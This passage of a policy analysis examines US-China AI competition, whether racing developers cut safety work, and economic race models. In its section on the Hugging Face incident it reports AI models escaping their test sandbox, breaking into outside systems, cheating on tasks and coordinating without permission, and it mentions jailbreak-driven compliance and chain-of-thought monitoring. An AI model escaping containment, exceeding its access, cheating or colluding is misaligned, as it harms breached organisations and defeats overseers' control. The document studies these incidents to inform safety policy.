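China can also gain influence with models that are slightly worse but much cheaper. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to keep them out of federal contract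 work and sensitive infrastructure.

The companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. In AISI's tests on hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The saving is smaller against cheap American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and more on the other two.

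Frontier mandates did not cause this shift, since Congress had passed none and California's law adds almost nothing to a large developer's prices. Repealing them would not reverse it. To reverse it, American companies would have to offer cheaper models or publish more open weights, as Amazon did with Ergo in December, though Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure.

Strong closed models still have a market. Interconnects describes a cycle in which the best closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models later do those tasks for much less money. A mandate that delayed new closed models would shorten the period in which American developers can charge high prices. They would lose revenue, which is a different kind of loss from falling behind in research or military power.

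### The rules Chinese developers already face

China already has an extensive framework for AI, as Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out, but objectors often assume that Chinese developers are free of the burdens a mandate would impose. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

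For a public chatbot, these rules are in some ways stricter than California's SB 53, which does not require a company to satisfy officials about what its model will say. But the Chinese rules mostly concern political and social order. The Interim Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover most of the internal use that worries Amodei.

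A model can therefore comply with Chinese censorship rules and still help criminals. According to Anthropic, CAISI found that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. Anthropic also reports that, as of 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

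China has begun to pay more attention to these risks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that version 3.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, explicitly includes loss of control. The framework is a policy document without the force of law. In November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The new law could be broader than anything in force in the United States if it covers training and internal use, but it will do little about catastrophic risk if it mainly extends the existing rules on content.

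Chinese companies have also taken safety steps of their own. Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model included outside evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese developer. DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Thorbecke sees this as a change from earlier practice. An analysis of 857 model releases up to mid-September 2026 found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them.

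At the end of 2026, Chinese developers were heavily regulated but had few legal duties to prevent catastrophes. The objectors are right that an American mandate on catastrophic risks would fall mainly on American companies, although Chinese companies are not free to release whatever they like.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot made the clearest sacrifice when it cut security content from Kimi's training before the open release. It had found that Kimi was getting better at breaking into software as its training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the skill came from security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later stages of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

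The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to take control of real programs with recently disclosed flaws, including the Linux kernel. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%, while the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, but it was still far better at these attacks than Kimi K3.

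Moonshot ran this test itself, and outsiders cannot check it. AISI found that the released model hacks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which confirms that it kept much of its ability. The model also remained good at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The company did not publish the uncut version's score on that test, so it is unknown how much the cuts reduced the model's general ability.

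Moonshot did not want an open-weight model to be more capable in a cyberattack than any model already available. According to the company, K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That standard depends on what American companies have released. If they held back stronger hacking models for longer, a foreign developer that followed Moonshot's principle would have to wait too, which would slow it a little. But the principle is voluntary, and other Chinese developers may not share it. By Moonshot's count, a competing model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the tasks.

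### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A shared rule would remove much of the fear that one country will gain from another's caution, and Amodei's plan eventually depends on such a rule. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control.

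The two governments described the result in general terms. Thorbecke reports that China's official summary had one line about preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Trump told journalists that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military actions. Thorbecke called this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

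An incident hotline would require less of both governments than a shared limit on the pace of development. If one country's AI system attacked the other's power grid without anyone's instruction, a quick call could keep the other government from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Neither government would have to reveal its best models or trust the other's inspectors. But a hotline is useful only after something has gone wrong, and it would not make either country's developers more careful. A shared limit would make them more careful, but each government would need a way to check that the other was obeying it.

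China's leaders may have their own reasons to want such limits. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party is obsessed with control and has little to gain from machines that threaten its hold on power. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation. But a country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down, so Beijing could also support a slowdown for competitive reasons. American negotiators would need to judge an agreement by what they could verify.

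### What a lead is worth

Anthropic argues in detail that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and those people can refuse. AI could do that work instead. China already uses AI to censor speech and monitor ethnic minorities, and its military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state would have been the first to use its ability to find and exploit flaws in other countries' software.

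An American lead could also make AI development safer. Anthropic expects that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will release models with less testing and governments will avoid new safety rules. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can likewise take more care when it is further ahead.

The argument against winning at any cost is that being first with an uncontrollable model is no advantage. Thorbecke compares it to owning the world's fastest racing car without working brakes. A hurried developer may also fail to protect its model from theft, which would let a rival take the lead without doing the development work. Safety rules that require strong security would help preserve the lead.

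Both arguments can be right, because a country can be harmed by falling behind and by neglecting safety. In a hypothetical case, a mandate would lower the chance of a catastrophe from American AI from 3% to 2% but raise the chance of a lasting Chinese lead from 10% to 12%. Someone who accepted those figures should support the mandate if they thought the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the Chinese lead. People who cite Chinese competition as a reason to oppose safety laws seldom give such figures, and without them it is impossible to tell how much risk they would accept to stay ahead.

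The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts and how it is used. Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line. If that is right, a lead of three to eight months gives the United States early use of each new ability, but not permanent dominance. American developers could also use part of the lead for safety work they would not otherwise have time to do, and a mandate is one way to make sure they do it.

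### Evidence to look for in 2027

The year 2027 will provide some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on American releases, but the effects of Anthropic's pause in general releases and the new chip rule will be hard to separate because they began within two weeks of each other. If Chinese models draw closer to the best American ones during the pause and then keep improving at the same speed, they depend little on American releases. If they stall a few months after the supply of new American models slows, copying probably matters a great deal. Other American developers may keep releasing models throughout, which would make the result harder to interpret.

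Private tests repeated every few months, with the same questions for both countries' models, would measure the gap better than public scores. Developers' training, testing and release dates would help to show how much a mandate delays development, and could also show whether it causes a single delay or a lasting slowdown. Chinese developers' private models will remain harder to assess. The text of China's promised AI law will show whether its developers face duties on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Later inspections and penalties will show whether officials enforce those duties.

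## Whether competing developers cut safety in practice

The race models predict that a developer will take less care if it expects its rivals to do the same. The largest American developers compete closely, so this effect should appear in how they test, monitor and report on their AI systems. It should also appear in experiments where ordinary people race for a prize.

### A race between paired players

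In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved further won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied split it.

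A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Under these rules, players who never changed their choice would earn the following on average.

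| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, a player earns more by matching a rival who is always Safe or always Unsafe. At these higher risks, as in Askell and colleagues' formula, Safe is the better choice only for a player who has enough trust that the rival will also be Safe.

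Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% group later.

The clearest other pattern in 2,888 decisions by 338 players was that players tended to follow their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

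The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was barely statistically significant when the analysis controlled for players' first-round choices (p = 0.048), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead seemed to slightly raise the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

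Fernández Domingos and Han point out that these later findings do not establish cause and effect. Each player had been reacting to the other for several rounds, so the opponent's last move was partly a response to the player's own earlier moves. Researchers who look for patterns after their first predictions fail are also more likely to find some by chance, so the tendency to follow an opponent needs a new experiment to confirm it.

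The two researchers also simulated a population of players who imitate whoever earns more. At a maximum risk of 10%, players who were always Unsafe came to dominate. At 60%, the most successful strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start Safe and then copy. This suggests that being careful becomes the better strategy when players personally stand to lose enough, which is the reasoning behind fines and liability. But the simulation matched the real players best when the simulated players' choices were highly random, and the real players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%.

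### From players to companies

The experiment had no comparison group of players who developed the technology alone, so the results cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. At most, they suggest that people already in a race respond to each other's carelessness.

A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Shared danger might make some players more careful, because their choices could hurt someone else, and others less careful, because they would bear only part of the harm and a careless rival could ruin them anyway.

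Companies also make decisions differently from a person playing alone online. A developer has managers, lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect, and it can talk to its rivals and watch them for months. These differences could make it more careful than the players, or its investors could press it to move faster. The experiment is most useful as a reason to check whether real developers cut their safety work after a rival has cut its own.

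### Rushed tests and missing reports

The best-known reports of rushed testing concern OpenAI. In 2024 people familiar with the launch of its GPT-4o model told The Washington Post that the company had hurried safety tests to meet a May release date. One said that staff had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", as Futurism recounted. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

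Competition could explain both, but companies without close rivals also set launch dates and then run short of time. Most of those who blame competition are insiders. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees warned that the company was "recklessly" racing for dominance. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes his charge that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

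Coxon had seen the work from the inside and gave up a job over it, which makes the charge more credible. But it is a judgment about the companies' motives, and it includes no example of either company shortening a test because of a rival. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the company was doing its best, though it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

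Better tools could also explain shorter testing periods. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy relied on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. If a computer can run in a day what used to take a team several weeks, a shorter period can cover just as much. However, it leaves experts less time to notice a danger that nobody designed a test for.

Missing safety reports are harder to interpret. Developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of the 857 model releases mentioned earlier, but many of those models were probably too weak to need one. A developer might also publish nothing because it had run no tests, or because it did not want competitors and journalists to learn of a weakness. Only the last reason clearly involves competition, and the percentage alone does not measure how common that reason is.

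### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy that sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what safeguards they need. A revision in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to change its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and asked Max Tegmark for comment. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which also funded Han's research on the race experiment.

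The clause makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will stop fewer crimes. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled model adds its own risk of an accident.

The clause would also be more dangerous if every developer adopted it. One careless release would let a second company relax its safeguards, and a third could then cite both to justify relaxing its own. Each could truthfully say that it had added little to the existing risk, even though together they had added a lot. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, and its promise to announce any use of the clause would at least let outsiders know when it had done so.

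Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in 2024. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that no longer promised to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because the company gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason. It does not show that Anthropic then trained a model it would otherwise have stopped. Later that year Anthropic also changed the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

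New laws have influenced these policies too. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and EU requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. By August it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI said the new version would cover training as well as deployment, but did not mention the clause about rivals in its announcement.

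### The causes of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. If competition leads developers to neglect safety, an investigation of this failure might be expected to find signs of it.

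OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident partly to the models. They had a tendency to cheat on their tasks, rarely gave up on ones that seemed impossible and found ways to work together without permission. The company also described failures of its own:

- It had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products to these internal tests.
- It monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these tests. By its estimate, the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.
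- One of its teams had noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. The tests then resumed.

OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized the earlier warning signs.

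OpenAI did not name competition as a cause. It asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, to investigate as well, but they examined only the events of 7 to 13 July. They had three researchers and six days, according to Platformer, and focused on how and why the agents coordinated the attack. Their inquiry was too narrow to show whether managers had earlier put speed ahead of monitoring.

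Competition could have contributed because monitoring uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If a test needs 1,000 chips, monitoring it takes about 200 more, which the company could otherwise use to develop its next model. Competition makes those chips more valuable and so increases the temptation to leave some tests unmonitored. But OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. A company with no rivals might have misjudged the danger in the same way.

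Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. Such errors can happen without competitive pressure, though hurried staff may make more of them. In all four cases, as at OpenAI, the models ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic describes this as standard for hacking tests, so both companies may have left out the safeguards more from industry habit than to save time.

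### Slowing down after a failure

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and reported significant delays to its research. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also slowed some of its training that summer to improve safety. Competition clearly does not stop a developer from slowing down after a serious public failure, but it is less clear whether a developer would accept similar delays before anything has gone wrong.

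Legal pressure may explain part of OpenAI's response. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before OpenAI published its full account, as CyberScoop reported. But OpenAI had already restricted its research systems immediately after the incident, so the officials may have influenced how much it disclosed more than how quickly it acted.

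In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If safety was the main reason, this would be a costly precaution. Mok cautions that company leaders' public positions also involve large financial, competitive and political interests.

Some cooperation came before the incident. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment. The companies let evaluators examine their best internal models, which California's law does not require. They may have wanted public goodwill or a say in future rules. Taking part together may also have made it easier to agree, because none had to give outsiders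 access while its main competitors refused.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also provided company computers and workspace and has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. About a month later OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

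The order of events fits Amodei's race to the top. But OpenAI had other reasons to admit outsiders. It had agreed in the White House Accord to hire an external auditor, and the Hugging Face incident had damaged confidence in its own monitoring. Nobody can therefore tell how much Anthropic's example contributed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report. They worked under older terms, with only the company's internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the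 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication. This is good evidence that a developer under strong competitive pressure can tolerate serious criticism. The criticism suggests that Anthropic's safety work had not kept up with its models. Competition might be the reason, but it might also be that there was no reliable method for ruling out hidden dangers, and more time might not have produced one.

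With its new access, METR next examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The deletions would serve both to protect Anthropic's lead and to avoid speeding up a dangerous race, and either may have been the motive. In both cases, competition reduced what the public learned.

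METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review from the same day, covered Anthropic's judgment of its own models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer has a commercial reason to decide that a borderline model is still below a threshold. However, the evidence was also ambiguous, and METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret it.

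### Publishing bad news

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed several failures that a developer concerned only with its competitive position would probably have kept quiet. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Since nobody had noticed the gap, it was presumably not a deliberate decision to save time.

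In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) listed more problems from Anthropic's report, including agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. He credited the company with revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself. California's law would have made Anthropic report something to the state, but probably in less detail.

Outside reviews can also change what a developer publishes. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) agreed with its conclusion on automated research but found the evidence inadequate, and expected the company to revise the public version. Without that review, readers would have had only Anthropic's word that the evidence was adequate.

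This openness may win Anthropic customers and staff, but it also gives competitors and critics material to use against the company. If Anthropic lost sales because of its disclosures while less open rivals did not, it might disclose less in its next report.

### How to separate competition from other causes

Ajeya Cotra points out that companies do not make standardized safety claims that others can check. This makes it hard to tell whether a developer has reduced its overall level of safety. Researchers can more easily measure the effort it puts into safety, such as days of testing, specialists' hours and the share of model activity it monitors.

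A useful study would compare those figures with rivals' release dates. Suppose a developer usually tests a new model for 60 days but stops after 35 when a competitor is about to launch. If this happened repeatedly with models of similar ability, competition would be a likely cause, unless automation had made the tests faster. The best evidence would come from cases where a rival's launch was delayed for an unrelated reason, such as a late delivery of chips. If the developer then lengthened its tests, it would be hard to explain the change by anything except the reduced pressure.

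Embedded evaluators could record the reasons managers give for shortening a test or leaving a training run unmonitored, which can't be learned from release dates. But companies might want to remove these reasons from published reports because the records would reveal their plans to competitors. An agreement to publish the records after a year or two, when the plans no longer matter commercially, might solve this problem.

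New experiments could correct the main weaknesses of the first. Some players should develop the technology alone, so that researchers can see what adding a rival changes. In some groups, one player's setback should also harm others. Researchers should register in advance the prediction that players copy a careless opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han also suggest testing remedies, including monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown.

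## How much a common rule would change: results from economic models

No government has yet limited how fast AI developers may work, so nobody can measure the effect of such a limit. Economists have modelled developers who choose between speed and safety, and compared how they behave with and without a rule. In most of the models, competing developers can end up going faster than they would if they decided together. Results differ on how often this happens and how much a rule would help, mainly because the models' assumptions differ.

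### Three developers in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a period of very fast progress. The period starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning by itself, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The total doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

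In the starting case, each developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers, and the period lasts 18 months. Halving the capability research adds only about four months, because a slower developer does the later work with more computing power.

The economic model includes two sources of danger. A capable AI model is dangerous every month it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the 5% share lowers the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A developer that slows down therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge but also spends more months there.

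#### From hazard to probability

Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, provided that it has not already happened. Adding up the hazard of every month gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe, P, is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The chance is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none has happened earlier. In the three-developer race, H is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance.

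#### Why each developer goes too fast

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the future profits of all three, so a developer that speeds up endangers its rivals as well as itself. But it counts only the danger to its own profits, a third of the total. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, from 33% if all three companies arrive together to 55% if it arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals.

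Suppose one developer considers taking a month longer. The delay lowers its expected value by 0.25% because later profits are worth less, and by another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Since it counts only a third of the hazard it avoids, it waits only if the month lowers H by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, nobody falls behind and the developers count all of the hazard, so they would accept a month's delay that lowered H by just 0.0025.

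### 18 months or 69

Gan's common rule sets the same level of capability research for every developer, the level that maximizes their combined expected profits. These results assume that each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
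| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The rule maximizes the developers' profits, so they would all want it even if they cared only about profits, as in the earlier game between two developers.

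The 69-month result depends heavily on the growth of computing power. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, after 69 months it has about 2,900 times as much as it started with, and 0.06% of that is more than its original supply. But companies buy chips because they expect better models to earn the money back. If models hardly improved for years, companies might buy fewer chips, and the period would last longer than 69 months.

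An American law that added 51 months would give up the country's lead over China, which is probably less than a year. The rule that adds at most 12 months is therefore a better guide to what the United States could achieve alone. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, less than half the reduction under the unlimited rule.

Gan also tested a case that resembles liability, in which the developers still compete for the prize but each takes into account all the hazard its own research adds. They cut capability research to 3.1% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Liability could therefore be a strong alternative to a speed limit, but only for a company that could pay for the damage.

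### A safety quota, one careful developer and the White House Accord

Most of the laws under discussion require safety work but don't limit speed. The closest equivalent in Gan's model is a rule that every developer must use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the starting level. This rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The chance doesn't fall further because safer models make speed less dangerous, so developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. If a common rule also limited speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

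Real developers would not stop serving customers, because they need the money. But a milder form of the same thing happens when safety research becomes more productive. Developers race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Safety requirements still reduce the danger considerably in the model, so this result is not an argument against them, but it does suggest that they cannot replace a limit on development speed.

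One developer's restraint achieves less than a rule. If it alone slows down to the common-rule level, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder restraint achieves a similar share:

| One developer's capability research | Rivals' capability research | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three do the same |
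|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Anthropic delayed the training of its next model without waiting for a law. By these figures, its restraint would do some good, and its rivals would not simply take its place. But if the prize is small compared with the companies' other future profits, rivals speed up slightly when one developer slows down a little.

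According to Gan, the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it requires controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed. The audits could still lower the danger if they led companies to do more or better safety work. The model cannot predict how well the audits will work.

In the model, only complete openness slows the race as much as a common rule does. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Companies that defend open-weight models might welcome this result, but publishing weights is not enough, because a developer can still keep its newest research private. Published findings would also reach criminals and foreign rivals, and the model leaves foreign rivals out.

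### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also supplied the 18 months. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The rule still removes most of the risk, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Many AI researchers think the danger is smaller than that. Gan cites surveys with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these are overall estimates and the figure for a full-speed race should be higher. The calibration fails below about 11.8%, because the other incentives alone push developers to spend more than 50% on capability research, however little importance the model gives to arriving early.

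The calibration also fails if the period of fast progress is shorter than about 13 months. When the same total danger is spread over fewer months, each month is more dangerous, so a developer can gain safety by hurrying through. If the importance of arriving early is kept at its original value, developers facing a period of 9 or 12 months race as fast as they can. A common rule still helps a great deal in those cases, so the failure shows only that the model cannot explain the assumed 50%.

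The calculation leaves out consumer benefits and the losses that a catastrophe would cause outside the three companies. The common rule delays the most advanced AI by 51 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. As a rough comparison, the delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than 74 months of the postponed benefits (51 divided by 0.69). Using the McKinsey estimate of generative AI's value that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited in 2024, 74 months of benefits would be worth about $16 trillion to $27 trillion.

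In the 25% case, Gan's formula gives a delay of about 30 months, and the break-even point rises to roughly 143 months of benefits. Permanently losing control of AI would be a far greater loss than either. But SB 53 also covers disasters that cost $1 billion, and preventing one of that size would not justify a delay of several years.

### When punishment becomes over-regulation

In other models, developers need a rule in fewer cases. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers racing through a series of rounds towards a large prize. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy competitors who earn more.

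If everyone is unsafe, they all finish sooner and earn s times as much per round, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. They would be better off if everyone were safe when s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Being better for everyone is not enough to make safety spread. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in total, and gets it s times as fast. Safety therefore wins out only if 3s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or

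p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they divide the possible risks into three ranges.

- **Below 33%:** developers do best if all of them take risks, and they do. A safety rule would reduce what they gain.
- **Between 33% and 78%:** developers would do best if all were safe, but competition makes them unsafe. A rule helps.
- **Above 78%:** the risk is high enough to make developers careful without a rule.

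Objectors can use this result to argue that a mandate does harm if the risk is low, but the model includes only the developers' gains. At a risk of 30%, an unsafe developer earns 1.05 times as much as a safe one (1.5 × 0.7). Harm to outsiders outweighs that advantage of 0.05 if the harm from each setback is equivalent to more than a sixth of a safe developer's earnings (0.05 ÷ 0.3). If the harm to the public is large, a rule could be worthwhile at much lower risks than 33%.

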